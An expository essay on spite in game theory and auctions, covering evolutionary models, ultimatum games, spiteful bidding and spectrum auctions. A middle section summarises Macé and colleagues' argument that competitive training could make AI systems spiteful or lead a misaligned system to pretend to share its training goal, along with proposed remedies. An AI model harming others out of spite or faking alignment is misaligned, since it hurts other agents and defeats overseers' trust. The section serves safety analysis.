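Spiteful behaviour reduces an agent's payoff by c, whatever its partner does. Agents more often visit partners that have brought them high payoffs, and they gradually forget old payoffs. Occasionally an agent compares itself with another and copies the other's behaviour if the other earns more per encounter. The results are averages over 200 simulations of a million rounds each.

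Every population ended up either entirely social or entirely spiteful, and spiteful agents took over when the ratio b/c was high enough. Both types learn to visit social agents, so spiteful agents get few visitors and rarely meet each other. Social agents cannot refuse visits, so they keep meeting spiteful agents, which lowers their average payoff.

In a simplified version, a single spiteful agent can take over the population if it does better than its victim, which happens when 3b − c > 2. The spiteful agent has one encounter and gets b. Its victim visits one social agent, is visited by another and is harmed by the spiteful one, so it averages (1 + 1 + c)/3. For b to exceed this average, the griefing factor must be above 3. If 50 agents met at random, the factor would have to be above 49.

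The result depends heavily on how agents measure success. If they copy whoever has the highest total payoff instead of the highest payoff per encounter, spite quickly dies out, because spiteful agents have fewer encounters. The result also depends on how fast agents forget. Spite took over in many conditions when agents forgot 1% of past payoffs each round, but not when they forgot only 0.1%, because they took too long to stop visiting agents who had turned spiteful. The agents in the model have no motives, so it explains how harmful behaviour can spread, but a preference for harm would need a further explanation.

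### Fair offers and prejudice

Spite can sometimes enforce fairness. In the ultimatum game, a spiteful player makes low offers and rejects low offers from others. Suppose players can make either a low offer of 0.1 of the sum or a fair offer of 0.5. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder 0.1 and the proposer 0.9, a griefing factor of 9. If everyone accepts low offers, a proposer earns 0.9 with a low offer and 0.5 with a fair one. Once more than 4/9 of responders reject low offers, the fair offer earns proposers more on average.

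Two spiteful players earn nothing from each other, so spite does not easily become common when players meet at random. Forber and Smead studied populations in which players mostly meet opponents of a different type. They found that fairness evolves through the emergence of spite, as *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) summarises it.

Patra and colleagues keep the assumption that players meet at random, but add prejudice. Some players are prejudiced and treat each other better than they treat the rest. When they deal with each other, they raise a low offer and reduce a high demand by an amount e. When they deal with unprejudiced players, they reduce a high offer and raise a low demand by the same amount, within the limits of the game. With offers of 0.1 and 0.5, spite remains uncommon as long as e is below 0.2. When e is above 0.2, spite suddenly rises to about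 half the population if selection is strong and there are 100 players.

The threshold is where two prejudiced spiteful players can first reach an agreement. One offers 0.1 + e and the other demands 0.5 − e, so the offer meets the demand once e reaches 0.2. With hostility towards outsiders but no favouritism, the sudden rise disappeared.

Spite does less harm in this result than the word implies. Above the threshold, with strong selection and 100 players, nearly everyone is prejudiced, so players mostly meet their own kind and accept each other's offers. In these encounters, a spiteful player earns the same as a prejudiced player who makes low offers and accepts them, which probably explains why spite settles at around half. The hostility persists mainly because few outsiders are left to harm.

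### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues argued in September 2023 that similar pressures could affect AI systems. Training changes a system so that it scores better, and the system may acquire goals that happened to go along with high scores. They worry that one of these goals could be to frustrate others. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment in which training made a system spiteful.

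Competition is the most direct way for agents to come to value a rival's loss. If developers let several candidate systems interact and keep the one with the highest score, each candidate improves its chances by lowering the scores of the others. A two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has the same effect. Schaffer's argument implies that the pressure to harm rivals weakens as the number of candidates grows, at least when each is compared with the average. If only the top candidate survives, harming the current leader may still be worthwhile in a large group. In either case, spite helps only if the systems can affect each other's scores. Two systems that solve the same maths problems separately gain nothing from it, even if the developers keep only the better one.

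Spite could also develop as a commitment, if training includes many games like Chicken and other agents can recognise a system that is willing to fight. A system that learns by imitation might pick up spite from people who retaliate even when this doesn't benefit them. Macé and colleagues add that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict with the other side's, and a system could learn the same mistake. Training with rival groups might produce hostility to outsiders, particularly if developers select for a group's success relative to other groups.

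Finally, training could produce a motive harsher than anything it rewarded. Suppose several systems cooperate because each would punish a defector forever. If none defects during training, none carries out the punishment, so training never corrects the threat for being excessive. A simple desire to harm defectors may also be easier to learn than a calculation of when punishment will deter. A 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which Macé and colleagues cite, offers some evidence of this in people. It found that people do not seem to consider deterrence consciously when they decide how to take revenge, and may take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

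### Changing the training

The proposed remedies follow from these routes. Developers could select systems on absolute performance instead of rank, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could remove games with strategic substitution, or reward a system for benefiting others. If a system learns from people, developers could tell them what kind of examples to give, and filter out pointless retaliation. Developers could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses.

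Some of these measures have drawbacks. Debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other, is competitive by design, so removing all zero-sum training would interfere with it. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that developers would need evidence that the changes don't make systems much less capable. Selecting on absolute performance looks like the easiest change when developers want a good score and use rank only because it is convenient.

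Punishment is harder to deal with. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, but only to deter it, not to make the offender suffer. Until developers can test a system's motives for punishing, they risk removing useful deterrence along with spite if they penalise every harmful act, or reinforcing vengefulness if they reward every effective punishment.

Macé and colleagues also doubt that changes in training can determine the goals of a misaligned system, one that does not pursue what its developers intended. They focus on preferences because agents tend to protect the ones they have, so an early reduction in spite could last. A system's final goals may grow out of motives it picks up early in training. Developers would then have to predict which motives the training produces and what those motives turn into. Alternatively, the early history may hardly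 matter, and the final goals may depend on what the training rewards and what kinds of goals the system learns most easily. Less competitive rewards could then help, but not if the system is only pretending to share the training goal. Macé and colleagues are not confident that the approach will work, but think it is worth some continued effort because a few of the measures may take little time or money.

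Reducing spite could also backfire, because other agents may offer a well-aligned system worse deals if they can tell it is less willing to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not know what determines the system's preferences, or may have already committed to a course of action. They also expect their measures to matter most for misaligned systems, whose bargaining position humans have less reason to protect. They consider reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

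The first of these reasons also weakens part of their case for concern. If other agents cannot observe a system's preferences, spite is useless as a commitment, so training would not select for it on that ground. Training could still do so if the systems can recognise each other's motives during training, even if outsiders cannot after release. Copies of the same system that play each other thousands of times might learn to predict each other well, while a stranger who meets one of them later would have much less information. Spite that develops because it directly helps a system win does not depend on visibility, so this objection does not weaken the case against selecting systems by rank.

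## Sealed-bid auctions for one item

In quantity competition, a firm profits from its spite only if its rival recognises it and produces less. But a bidder in an auction can harm a rival that is unaware of the spite, because under some rules a losing bid sets the price the winner pays.

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

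A selfish bidder in a first-price auction bids less than the item is worth to it, because it would gain nothing by winning at full value. In a second-price auction, it bids exactly what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but the price is the best rival bid. If the item is worth 5 to the bidder, bidding 8 instead of 5 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 5 and 8, and the bidder then pays more than the item is worth to it. Bidding 3 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 3 and 5, and the bidder then misses a profit. Bidding 5 is therefore best whatever the others do.

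### How a loser raises the winner's price

Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, give a simple example. The item is worth 5 to A and 10 to B. If both bid truthfully in a second-price auction, B wins, pays 5 and makes a profit of 5. If A bids 8 instead, B still wins but pays 8, and its profit falls to 2. A pays nothing either way, so any spite makes A prefer the higher bid.

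This works only if A is right that B will outbid it. If the item is worth 7 to B and B bids 7, A's bid of 8 wins, and A pays 7 for something worth 5 to it. A loses 2. B also loses 2, because it would have bought the item for 5 if A had bid truthfully. When B bids truthfully, an accidental win by A always costs both sides the same amount, so the griefing factor is 1.

Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, work out how high A should bid if it has g = 1 and doesn't know B's value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B bids truthfully, so if A overbids and wins by accident, A's loss equals the profit it denies B, and the two cancel out. Overbidding therefore benefits A only when B still wins and pays A's bid b instead of A's value v. This happens with probability 1 − b and is worth b − v, so A maximises (1 − b)(b − v) by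 bidding halfway between v and 1.

### The equilibrium bids

A spiteful rival would not bid truthfully either, which makes accidents more expensive. Brandt and colleagues look for bids that are best replies to each other. In the simplest version there are n bidders with the same spite weight α. Their values are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, and each bidder knows only its own value v. The equilibrium bids are

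first price: v(n − 1)/(n − α)

second price: (v + α)/(1 + α)

Both formulas follow from comparing what a bidder gains and loses by bidding as if its value were higher by a small amount d.

Suppose everyone in the first-price auction bids a fraction k of their value. The bidder then raises its bid by kd. With probability vⁿ⁻¹ all rivals have lower values, so it would have won anyway and now pays kd more. Its objective gives this loss the weight 1 − α. With probability (n − 1)vⁿ⁻²d, the strongest rival's value lies between v and v + d, and the higher bid takes the item away from that rival. The bidder gains about v − kv and the rival loses about the same. The first change has weight 1 − α and the second has weight α, so together they are worth v − kv. At the best bid, the expected cost and benefit are equal:

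(1 − α)k = (n − 1)(1 − k)

This gives k = (n − 1)/(n − α). Spite makes a bidder care less about what it pays, so it bids closer to its value. Brandt and colleagues describe such bidders as "more truthful".

In the second-price auction, let b be the bid and b′ the rate at which it rises with v. A higher bid helps the bidder when exactly one rival has a higher value, which has probability (n − 1)(1 − v)vⁿ⁻². The winner then pays b′d more, and this is worth αb′d to the bidder. But with probability (n − 1)vⁿ⁻²d, the higher bid overtakes a rival with almost the same value. The bidder then pays about b for an item worth v, while the rival escapes the same loss. The weights again add up to 1, so this costs b − v. At the best bid,

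α(1 − v)b′ = b − v

A bidder with value 1 has no higher-value rival to harm, so it bids 1. The straight line that meets both conditions is b = (v + α)/(1 + α). The number of bidders cancels out because both events require all the other n − 2 rivals to have lower values.

A second-price bidder bids above its value by a fraction α/(1 + α) of the gap between that value and 1. For α = 1/2, which is the same as g = 1, the fraction is one third. Against a truthful rival, it would be one half.

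### What the seller earns

With two bidders and α = 1/2, the first-price bid is 2v/3. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller expects revenue of 4/9. The second-price bid is (2v + 1)/3. The lower bid sets the price and the lower value averages 1/3, so the seller expects 5/9. With selfish bidders, the seller would expect 1/3 in either format.

| Spite weight α | Revenue, first price | Revenue, second price | Profit per bidder, first price | Profit per bidder, second price |
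|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.351 | 0.394 | 0.158 | 0.136 |
| 0.25 | 0.381 | 0.467 | 0.143 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.619 | 0.067 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

The seller's gain from spite equals the bidders' loss. The total gain from the sale doesn't fall, because when bidders are equally spiteful, the one that values the item most still bids the most and wins. Spite raises the seller's revenue less when there are more bidders. With ten bidders and α = 1/2, the seller earns 0.86 in the first-price auction and 0.88 in the second-price auction, compared with 0.82 when bidders are selfish.

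Brandt and colleagues prove that the second-price auction earns more than the first-price auction for every α strictly between 0 and 1. *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) gives a shorter proof for two bidders. The second-price auction earns more because its bidders can hurt a rival even when that rival wins, whereas a first-price bidder can hurt a rival only by taking the item from it.

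A second-price winner can therefore pay more than the item is worth to it. If α = 1/2 and the two values are 0.4 and 0.3, the bids are 0.60 and 0.53, and the winner loses 0.13. With two bidders, the probability of such a loss is α/(1 + α), or one third when α = 1/2. This never happens in a first-price auction, because nobody bids above their value.

By the revenue equivalence theorem, the two formats earn the same from selfish bidders. They also earn the same at α = 1, because a completely malicious bidder is indifferent to its own profit, so its own value does not affect how it ranks its options. A bidder with value 0 could copy the bid of a bidder with value 1, which always wins and so holds its rivals' profits to zero. In equilibrium, every bidder must therefore hold its rivals' profits to zero on average, and the seller collects the whole expected value of the item. In the first-price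 auction, everyone bids their value, so each winner breaks even. In the second-price auction, some winners gain and others lose, and these amounts cancel out on average.

The ranking also depends on what bidders know. Brandt and colleagues find that revealing the bidders' values reduces revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price ones. This happens in the two-bidder example with α = 1/2. When both values are known, each bidder prefers to win at any price below the midpoint of the two values and to lose at any price above it. The price in either format is then the midpoint, which averages 1/2, compared with 5/9 in the second-price auction and 4/9 in the first-price auction when values are private.

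### Spite or caution

Morgan and colleagues derived the same formulas separately, with g in place of α, to explain why people in laboratory auctions bid more than the theory of selfish bidders predicts. For first-price auctions, the usual explanation is risk aversion: bidders accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations from bids in these auctions, because a bidder with spite weight α bids exactly like a selfish one that values a profit of x at x to the power 1 − α. At α = 1/2, for instance, the equivalent selfish bidder values a profit at its square root.

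Spite and risk aversion predict different bids in second-price auctions. A selfish bidder should bid its true value in these auctions however much it dislikes risk, so risk aversion cannot explain bids above value. Risk aversion also implies that first-price auctions earn more than second-price auctions, while spite implies the opposite. Morgan and colleagues suggest checking whether the same people overbid in both formats, and whether they bid less aggressively against machines than against people.

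A third explanation is that people enjoy winning. In Morgan and colleagues' analysis, this would raise bids by the same amount at every value. Spite raises first-price bids most for bidders with high values, but it raises second-price bids most for bidders with low values, because they are most likely to lose and set the price. At α = 1/2, a bidder who values the item at 0 bids 0.33 in a second-price auction, while one who values it at 0.9 bids 0.93.

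They also consider the English auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. While at least three bidders remain, a bidder that leaves will not set the final price, so spite gives it no reason to stay once the price passes its own value. Once only two remain, each stays until the price reaches what it would have bid in a second-price auction. Bidding is therefore more truthful in an English auction than in a second-price auction with the same bidders, but the seller earns the same from both because the last two bidders decide the price.

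### When some bidders are more spiteful than others

When bidders are unequally spiteful, the item can go to the one who values it less. Suppose only one of two bidders in a second-price auction is spiteful, with g = 1. The selfish bidder bids truthfully, so the spiteful one bids halfway between its own value and 1. If the selfish bidder values the item at 0.7 and the spiteful one at 0.5, the spiteful bidder bids 0.75 and wins, although the item is worth 0.2 more to the other. The lower-value bidder wins in a quarter of such auctions.

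| Average per auction | Both selfish | One bidder with g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 0.333 | 0.458 |
| Profit of the spiteful bidder | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Profit of the selfish bidder | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Total | 0.667 | 0.625 |

The spiteful bidder gives up 0.042 in profit to reduce the selfish bidder's profit by 0.125, a griefing factor of 3. The seller gains what the selfish bidder loses, but no one gains what the spiteful bidder gives up. A reputation for spite doesn't help here, because the selfish bidder still bids truthfully, rather than lowering its bid, when it knows its rival is spiteful.

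Sharma and Sandholm find the same kind of misallocation in first-price auctions. In one example, a bidder with value 0.7 and g = 0.7 bids 0.53 and beats a bidder with value 0.9 and g = 0.1, who bids 0.46. They also report that the revenue ranking can reverse. For bidders with g = 0.9 and g = 0.1, they calculate revenue of 0.63 in the first-price auction and 0.49 in the second-price auction.

This reversal is doubtful. Their solution makes every first-price bid a fixed fraction of the bidder's value, so the more spiteful bidder offers up to 0.90 even though the other bidder never offers more than about 0.50. The more spiteful bidder could win just as surely by offering slightly more than 0.50, so these bids are not an equilibrium. The second-price example shows that the misallocation doesn't depend on this error.

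Bidders may also dislike only some of their rivals. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (Chen and Kempe, 2009) studies auctions in which each bidder is spiteful towards the same number of others and indifferent to the rest. For both formats, its formulas amount to multiplying g by the share of rivals that are foes. If one of ten rivals is a foe, a second-price bidder with g = 1 raises its bid a twelfth of the way from its value to 1, compared with a third of the way if all ten are foes. Spite towards a single rival in a large auction therefore changes bids very little, unless the bidder knows when that rival is about to win.

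### Repeated auctions

Brandt and Weiß (2001), in *Vicious strategies for Vickrey auctions*, propose a strategy for repeated second-price auctions that inflicts losses on competitors. The bidder does better relative to the group, but not necessarily in absolute terms.

The case with values of 5 and 10 shows why it helps to know a rival's bid. Suppose B always bids 10. A can find this out by bidding 11 once, which wins the item at a price of 10 and costs A 5. After that, A can bid 9.99 and take away almost all of B's profit at no cost to itself. If A has g = 0.1, the experiment pays for itself after about nine more auctions. In a single auction, A would have to weigh the harm to B against the risk of accidentally winning at a loss.

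But A's high bid is also risky for A. If B notices the pattern and bids 9.98, A has to pay almost twice what the item is worth to A, while B gives up a profit of only 0.01. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* models bidders who know each other's values, and in that model bidders with the higher value respond to spiteful overbidding this way, by bidding less than their value.

The outcome of such a contest is hard to predict, even in a single first-price auction. With these values and g = 0.1 for both, Sharma and Sandholm show that any price from about 5.5 to 9.5 can be an equilibrium. Within that range, A prefers to lose and B prefers to win, so each would like to convince the other that it will not change its bid.

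Odd bids in repeated auctions don't prove spite, particularly when software makes them. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* discusses a finding by Kolumbus and Nisan that when bidding algorithms learn from experience in second-price auctions, the runner-up may never settle on bidding its true value, however long they play. This is probably because a bidder that loses anyway earns the same from many different bids, so it has little to learn from.

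### Several identical items

*Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions* (Vetsikas and Jennings, 2007) extends the analysis to m identical items and bidders that each want one. The m highest bidders win and all pay the same price, either the highest losing bid or the lowest winning bid.

If the highest losing bid sets the price, the second-price formula still holds for any number of items. If the lowest winning bid sets it, spite can have a stronger effect, because a winner that raises its own price also raises the price for the m − 1 other winners. For each unit the price rises, the winner loses 1 − α from its own payment and gains α(m − 1) from the others' payments, a net loss of 1 − αm. Bidders therefore bid below their value when α is less than 1/m, truthfully when α equals 1/m, and above their value when α is greater.

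Vetsikas and Jennings conjecture that the revenue ranking reverses at the same point. Their formulas fit this conjecture for four bidders and two items. At α = 1/4, the average price is 0.52 if the highest losing bid sets it and 0.48 if the lowest winning bid does. At α = 1/2, it is 0.60 under both rules. At α = 1, it is 0.70 under the first rule and 0.80 under the second. The two winners' values average 0.70, so winners under the second rule lose money on average.

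In their simulations, bidders with α = 1/n, where n is the number of bidders, always earned more than their opponents. Schaffer's condition for survival in a small population implies this weight. Aggressive bidders still lowered everyone's profits, and a single bidder who was less aggressive than all the others earned much more than they did.

### Keyword auctions

Search engines sell advertising positions by a related method. The highest bidder gets the top position, the second-highest gets the next, and each pays the next bid below its own whenever a user clicks its ad. In *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*, Zhou and Lukose (2006) study advertisers with lexicographic spite, who raise a rival's payment only when this leaves their own unchanged.

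In one example, a click is worth $1.00 to the first advertiser and $0.50 to the second, and the top position attracts twice as many clicks as the next. The two bid $1.00 and $0.50, and a third advertiser bids $0.10. The second advertiser pays $0.10 per click for any bid between the other two, so it can raise its bid to $0.99 without paying more. This nearly wipes out the first advertiser's profit, so the first advertiser does better by bidding $0.98 and taking the cheaper second position. The second advertiser now holds the top position and pays $0.98 for clicks worth $0.50 to it, so it undercuts the first advertiser in turn.

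The bids fall cent by cent until they reach $0.56 and $0.55, where the first advertiser no longer gains by moving down. After dozens of rounds, it pays $0.55 per click instead of the original $0.50.

Three mutually vindictive advertisers may have no pure equilibrium, meaning no fixed set of bids that nobody wants to change. Suppose a click is worth $0.30 to each of them, a fourth advertiser bids $0.10, and the second and third positions get 80% and 50% as many clicks as the first. Each of the lower two wants to bid one cent less than the advertiser above it. The middle advertiser prefers the top position to its own if the lowest of the three bids is under $0.20, and prefers the third position to its own if that bid is over $0.175. Every possible bid meets at least one of these conditions, so there is no pure equilibrium. A pure equilibrium can exist with other values, and always exists when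 there is only one vindictive pair. In sponsored search, Liang and Qi (2007) find that even one malicious bidder makes an equilibrium vulnerable.

To see whether this happens in practice, Zhou and Lukose collected the top seven bids for 55 keywords related to "inkjet". In about 40% of neighbouring pairs, the bids were equal or one cent apart. Commercial bidding software offered a rule called "Gap Jammer" that closed the gaps between neighbouring bids. This is good evidence that advertisers bid just below each other, but weak evidence of spite. Some advertisers may have been trying to exhaust a rival's limited budget so that they could take its position cheaply, which would be strategic harm. Others may have followed the nearest competitor's bid out of habit.

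### The dollar auction

Losing bidders pay nothing in the auctions above. In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik proposed in 1971, two bidders take turns raising their bids for a prize. The higher bidder wins, but both pay what they bid. In experiments a dollar often sells for much more than a dollar, because a bidder that has already committed money would rather raise its bid a little than lose its whole bid.

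Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that selfish bidders with known, limited budgets should not escalate. Suppose the prize is worth 10, both budgets are 30, and bids are whole numbers. A bidder at 21 can raise its bid to the limit of 30 by adding 9, which is less than the prize is worth, so a rival far behind has no profitable way to win. By the same reasoning, 12 is a safe position, and so is 3. The first bidder therefore opens with 3, the other passes, and the first earns 7.

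In *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, Waniek, Niescieruk and colleagues pit a spiteful bidder against a selfish one that follows O'Neill's strategy and doesn't suspect its rival's spite. After the selfish bidder opens at 3, the spiteful bidder can jump to 12, and the selfish one gives up. The spiteful bidder loses 2 by paying 12 for a prize of 10, while the selfish one loses 3 instead of gaining 7. The griefing factor is 5, so a rate of sacrifice above 0.2 is enough to make the jump worthwhile for the spiteful bidder.

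The spiteful bidder can also keep its victim in the auction by raising only one unit at a time. The bids run 3, 4, 12, 13, 21 and 30. The selfish bidder expects each of its jumps to end the auction, and loses 21. The spiteful bidder wins the prize but still loses 20. Each extra round costs each bidder 9, a griefing factor of 1, so only a bidder with α above 1/2 prefers to prolong the auction.

The victim has to be very slow to learn, since a selfish opponent would never have answered a bid of 3 with 4. Escalation also doesn't require spite, as Waniek and colleagues cite work by Leininger and by Demange in which selfish bidders escalate because they randomise or are unsure of each other's strength. But the example shows how much the seller can gain from spite. The seller collects 51 for a prize worth 10, compared with 3 if both bidders had been selfish.

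## Auctions of many licences: raising a rival's bill and buying to keep it out

A bidder that pushes up the price in a second-price auction risks winning an item it doesn't want. Governments have often sold radio spectrum to mobile phone companies through the combinatorial clock auction, which removes much of this risk. It extends the second-price rule to many licences at once, so a company can win the licences it wants and still raise the price its rivals pay for theirs.

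### How the auction works

The auction begins with clock rounds. The auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence, and every bidder states how many it wants at those prices. If bidders together want more licences of a type than are available, the auctioneer raises its price and asks again. These rounds end when demand no longer exceeds supply for any type, but no bidder has won any licences yet.

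In the supplementary round that follows, bidders submit sealed bids for as many packages (combinations of licences) as they like. Only one bid per bidder can win. The auctioneer considers all bids from both stages and picks the compatible set of bids with the highest total.

The auctioneer calculates a winner's price by taking the most that the other bidders would have paid in total without that winner, then subtracting what they bid for the packages they actually win. A winner's own bids therefore help determine which package it wins, but don't affect the price it pays for that package.

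The clock rounds limit the supplementary bids. A bidder can bid any amount for the package it wanted in the last clock round. For a larger package, it can bid at most that amount plus the price of the extra licences when it stopped asking for them. A bidder that gave up a second licence at a price of 5 has in effect said that it values that licence at no more than 5.

### Two licences

Suppose two identical licences are for sale. A values one at 10 and both at 12, while B values one at 9 and both at 10. If they bid these amounts, each wins one licence, because their bids for one licence add up to 19, which is more than either bid for both. Without A, B would have won both licences, for which it bid 10. It instead wins one, for which it bid 9, so A pays the difference of 1. By the same calculation, B pays 12 − 10 = 2.

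If B bids 14 for both instead of 10, each still wins one licence, because 19 is more than 14. B still pays 2, but A now pays 14 − 9 = 5, which is 4 more than before. Raising A's bill costs B nothing, so even lexicographic spite is enough to motivate it. If B knew that A had bid 10 for one licence, it could bid 18.99 for both and wipe out almost all of A's profit.

The bluff backfires if A has little use for a single licence. Suppose A values one licence at 4 and both at 12. B's bid of 14 for both then exceeds the total of 13 that A and B bid for one licence each (4 from A and 9 from B), so B wins both and pays 12 for licences worth 10 to it.

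| A's value for one licence | B's bid for both | Result | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | One each | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 14 | One each | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | One each | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | B wins both | 0 | −2 |

In the failed bluff, A and B each end up 3 worse off than if B had bid honestly, so the griefing factor is 1. It is also 1 when a spiteful bidder accidentally wins a second-price auction for one item.

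### The knock-out bid

B can use the clock rounds to find out whether the bluff is safe. If B bids honestly, it stops asking for a second licence at a price of 1, and can later bid only 1 more for both licences than for one. To be allowed to bid 14 for both, it has to keep asking for two until the price reaches 5. A gives up its second licence at a price of 2, so the clock stops when B does the same at 5. By then A has offered 5 for one licence. Added to B's bid of 9 for one licence, this makes 14, so B can bid just under 14 for both without any chance of winning them.

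B can also guarantee itself a licence. Because A gave up its second licence at a price of 2, the rules let A bid at most 2 more for both licences than for one. B is therefore certain to win a licence if it bids more than 2 for one. B's knock-out bid is 2, the amount a bidder must exceed on its final clock package to be certain of winning something. A's knock-out bid is 5, roughly what A ends up paying.

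If A valued one licence at 4 and both at 12, it would ask for two licences until the price reached 6 per licence, and then for none. B would see that A had never bid for a single licence, and that a bid of 14 could therefore win.

Janssen and Karamychev (2013), in *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions*, analyse this for bidders with lexicographic spite. In their example, three identical companies compete for three licences in each of two frequency bands. Each wins one licence per band, a package it values at 40. Each pays 16.5 if they all bid their true values, but 23 if they bid truthfully in the clock rounds and then bid as much as they can for larger packages. Some of these later bids are for all three licences in one band, a package none of the companies wants.

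The companies also have a reason to bid dishonestly in the clock rounds. A company that asks for a larger package for longer can bid more against its rivals later, while its own bill depends on what they do. If all three do this, they pay at least 39 for packages worth 40.

This result depends on each company expecting the others not to bid for packages smaller than their final clock package. This expectation is reasonable for established operators that need a minimum amount of spectrum to keep serving their customers. But if all three companies in the example also placed the highest permitted bids on small packages, they would win combinations that none of them wants, at prices of 26, 7 and 14.

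A knock-out bid is also harder to calculate in practice, because bidders usually see only the total demand in each round. In the example, this raises the bid that guarantees a win from 23 to 29. *Strategic Complexities in the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Gretschko, Knapek and Wambach, 2016) cites a 2014 calculation by the economists Lawrence Ausubel and Oleg Baranov, which implies that companies in the British auction of 2013 would have had to bid between 245% and 1,092% of the final clock prices to be certain of their final packages. Some auctions avoid this problem with an additional limit on bids, based on the final clock prices, so that nobody can change who wins what if demand equals supply when the clock stops. Ofcom, the British regulator, decided against this limit because it would let bidders raise each other's prices without risk.

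Gretschko and colleagues argue that even a company interested only in profit has to consider whether its rivals are spiteful. In their example, two companies, A and B, compete in a band with two licences, while C wants two licences in another band. C also bids 16 for both licences in the first band, which they say raises A's bill from 0 to 8. Under the paper's own rules, this bid would have no effect, because C can win with only one of its bids, and its bid for the second band gives a higher total when combined with the other companies' bids. But C could still raise A's bill to 8 by asking for all four licences until the price in the first band reached 8, and then bidding just under 31 for all of them. In the paper, A protects itself by asking for only one licence from the start, giving up any chance of a second, but this would not help if C kept asking for all four.

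### Why strong bidders hide

The clock rounds are supposed to help bidders learn what the licences are likely to cost. Janssen and Kasberger (2019), in *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction*, show that spite interferes with this learning. In their model, two bidders with lexicographic spite divide a quantity of spectrum. Strong bidders imitate weaker ones, because a bidder that reveals a high value in the clock rounds shows its rival how far the rival can safely raise the price.

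As a result, the auction cannot both reveal all the bidders' values in the clock rounds and always give the spectrum to those who value it most. In the equilibria that do allocate it efficiently, bidders ask for everything at first, then abruptly switch to honest demands, so they learn little from the clock. If the bidders are uncertain enough about each other, no equilibrium is efficient. Janssen and Kasberger attribute this to the clock rounds, because an auction with the same payment rule but no clock always has an efficient equilibrium.

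Spiteful bidders may inflate their demand or reduce it. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, find equilibria of both kinds. Janssen and Karamychev expect inflated demand when small packages are of little use to the bidders. Making winners pay their own bids doesn't completely remove the problem. *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (2022) finds that a bidder facing a stronger rival can still raise that rival's costs under such a rule.

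### Switzerland, Austria and Israel

Three spectrum auctions have led to suspicions of spite. For the first two, the regulators published what each company won and paid.

| Auction | Company | Spectrum | Price | Price per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland 2012 | Sunrise | 160 MHz | CHF 482 million | CHF 3.0 million |
| | Swisscom | 255 MHz | CHF 360 million | CHF 1.4 million |
| | Orange | 160 MHz | CHF 155 million | CHF 1.0 million |
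| Austria 2013 | A1 Telekom | 140 MHz | €1,030 million | €7.4 million |
| | T-Mobile | 90 MHz | €654 million | €7.3 million |
| | Hutchison | 50 MHz | €330 million | €6.6 million |

The Swiss figures come from BAKOM (2012), the federal communications office. Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for much less spectrum, and three times as much as Orange for the same total amount. Sunrise did get more of the valuable 900 MHz band than Orange (30 MHz against 10 MHz), but Swisscom won as much low-frequency spectrum as Sunrise.

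These differences could arise without spite. In the two-licence example, B pays twice as much as A for an identical licence even when both bidders are honest, because A has more use for a second one. If Swisscom, the market leader, had more use for additional spectrum than its rivals, its honest bids would have made Sunrise's package expensive. A company that refused to bid above its budget could also have paid more than its rivals, because it could not bid much for large packages and so could not raise their bills. Sunrise (2012) described its payment as an investment in the best frequencies, and swissinfo.ch reported that all three companies said they were satisfied. These statements are weak evidence, since a company has little reason to tell investors that it overpaid.

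There is more evidence about the bidding itself from Austria. According to *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013), a press release by the Austrian regulator RTR, the clock ran for 72 rounds, after which the second-price rule would have brought in about €770 million. The three companies then submitted more than 4,000 supplementary bids, over 65% of them for the largest packages allowed, which each contained about half of the spectrum. They bid almost as much as the rules permitted for these packages, but at times only 60 to 70% of the limit for smaller ones. The auction raised €2 billion. RTR estimated that it would have raised about €1 billion without the bids for very large packages, which had little chance of winning.

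This closely matches the strategy that Janssen and Karamychev describe, but doesn't establish a motive. At least one of the companies wanted a large package. A1 Telekom won half of the spectrum, the most it was allowed to buy. Its parent company, Telekom Austria (2013), said on the day the auction ended that four of A1's blocks had been left unsold in the clock rounds. By buying them in the supplementary round, A1 got 40% more spectrum for only 3% more money.

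Two of the three companies challenged the auction in court, and the Administrative Court upheld it in December 2014. Individual operators argued that they had to bid too much because two rivals could have left the third with nothing. RTR's *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014) replies that any company could have protected itself with a knock-out bid once the clock had left room for all three, and that only higher bids on a small package give this protection. If so, fear of being left with nothing doesn't explain the high bids on large packages, unless the companies misunderstood the rules.

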